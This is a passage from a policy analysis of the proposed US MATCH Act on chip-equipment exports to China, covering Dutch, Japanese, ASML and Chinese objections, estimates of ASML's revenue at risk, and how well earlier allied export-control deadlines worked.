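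### Objections and replies

The Dutch government objects above all to another country deciding its export policy. Prime Minister Rob Jetten said that Europeans must be able to determine their own economic future, and called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules (ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026).

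The sponsors can reply that allies get the first chance to act, and that US law already covers many Dutch machines but exempts them from licensing. That answers the charge that the act would create an entirely new kind of jurisdiction. It does little to address concerns about Dutch sovereignty, since the Netherlands would have to refuse a sale and could choose only how to do so. Jetten's claim that the act is unnecessary is harder to judge, because the Dutch government doesn't publish its refusals.

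According to ABC News, other European countries support the Dutch position because the act would set a precedent for Washington imposing its export policy on them. Some Dutch members of parliament want European measures to protect ASML, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The European Commission could add the US rules to the EU blocking statute, but ASML would then face conflicting US and EU laws. The sponsors' better answer to European objections is the "same practical effect" test, which lets governments keep their own legal methods.

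Japan, like the Netherlands, has preferred discreet restrictions because it fears Chinese retaliation, and a public deadline makes discretion difficult. Baumgartner's June text partly addresses this concern by letting US officials submit their certifications to Congress confidentially, but Chinese fabs would soon notice if their orders stopped arriving.

ASML argues that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking, and it told Dutch members of parliament that the act could provoke retaliation. The bill addresses the first concern by cutting off Chinese toolmakers as well as fabs. Baumgartner's substitute would have officials consider controls on deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place, all of which a Chinese toolmaker would need. Such controls could slow Chinese toolmaking until Chinese suppliers can make the components. But they would also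 give those suppliers a guaranteed market, so the long-term effect is uncertain.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports the Chinese government's objection to the curbs. The exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs reduces the supply chain risk for companies such as Samsung. It doesn't protect foreign carmakers and appliance makers that buy older chips from SMIC or Hua Hong, because the April bills cover all of the two chipmakers' fabs. China could also cause shortages by retaliating, as it did in the Nexperia dispute.

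### What ASML could lose

The published estimates differ mainly in how much of ASML's Chinese business they treat as exposed.

| Estimate | Sales at risk | Compared with the €8.9 billion ASML expects from China in 2026 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar, an investment research firm | €5 billion to €7 billion | 56 to 79 percent | ASML could sell most of the machines elsewhere |
| IO+, citing the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* | Up to $9 billion | Most or nearly all of it | A ban on both sales and servicing |

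ABC News reported Morningstar's figures, and the higher estimate comes from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The $9 billion looks like an upper limit, because some of ASML's Chinese revenue comes from foreign-owned fabs and some comes from dry lithography machines, which the April bills don't automatically cover at every fab.

Neither figure is a forecast of lost revenue, because ASML can resell some of its capacity:

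net loss = sales at risk × (1 − share that ASML can replace elsewhere)

If €7 billion were at risk and ASML replaced three-quarters of it, the company would lose €1.75 billion, about 4 percent of its expected 2026 sales. If it replaced only a quarter, it would lose €5.25 billion, or about 12 percent. Current demand for ASML's machines makes the first case more likely. Service revenue is harder to replace, because ASML can't move the machines that are already in China.

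Tokyo Electron may have more to lose than ASML relative to its size. It has depended more on China, and it has strong competitors for most of its products, so it might find it harder to win replacement orders. Its losses would depend largely on which etching and deposition tools US officials put on the list.

### Have such deadlines worked?

The closest precedent is the agreement that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached in Washington on 27 January 2023. The US government had restricted its own toolmakers the previous October and then pressed the two allies to follow. The three governments never published the agreement, and it had no statutory deadline like the one in the MATCH Act.

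Japan's controls took effect 177 days after the agreement, and the Dutch controls after 217 days. Both governments would have missed a 150-day deadline, even though they had already agreed to act, but would have met a 240-day one. They can move faster, as the Netherlands did when it amended its controls in September 2024. So 150 days is enough time to change the rules, but it may not be enough if allies must first negotiate the changes.

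The 2023 agreement also produced much less than the MATCH Act demands. Both allies restricted exports by type of machine but could still approve sales, and neither adopted the American list of restricted buyers. Chinese fabs switched to the NXT:1980i, and China bought a growing share of ASML's immersion machines.

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that US officials had then made a more explicit threat, telling allies they might apply a foreign direct product rule to companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. That September, the Dutch government took over licensing of ASML's NXT:1980i. The threat may have contributed to that decision, which changed little in practice. In December, BIS gave up much of its leverage by exempting the Netherlands and Japan from its new rules without requiring equivalent controls.

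The MATCH Act would restore that leverage on paper by making the consequence automatic, but much would depend on the administration, because it decides what has the "same practical effect". An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands, or to protect a trade truce with China, could accept a modest Dutch offer as sufficient. Congress could object but would have few quick remedies.

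A public deadline also gives Chinese fabs time to stock up. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion machines a year, they could receive about 37 more in 150 days, or 59 if officials used the 90-day extension, provided the Dutch government licensed the sales. The Dutch government could prevent most of this by withholding licences while it negotiated, and Japan could do the same for machines on its own list.

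Given this record, the deadline would probably lead both allies to tighten their controls further, but they are less likely to adopt the full American policy within 150 days. If they didn't, BIS would have to choose between accepting less and enforcing US rules against two of the United States' closest partners.
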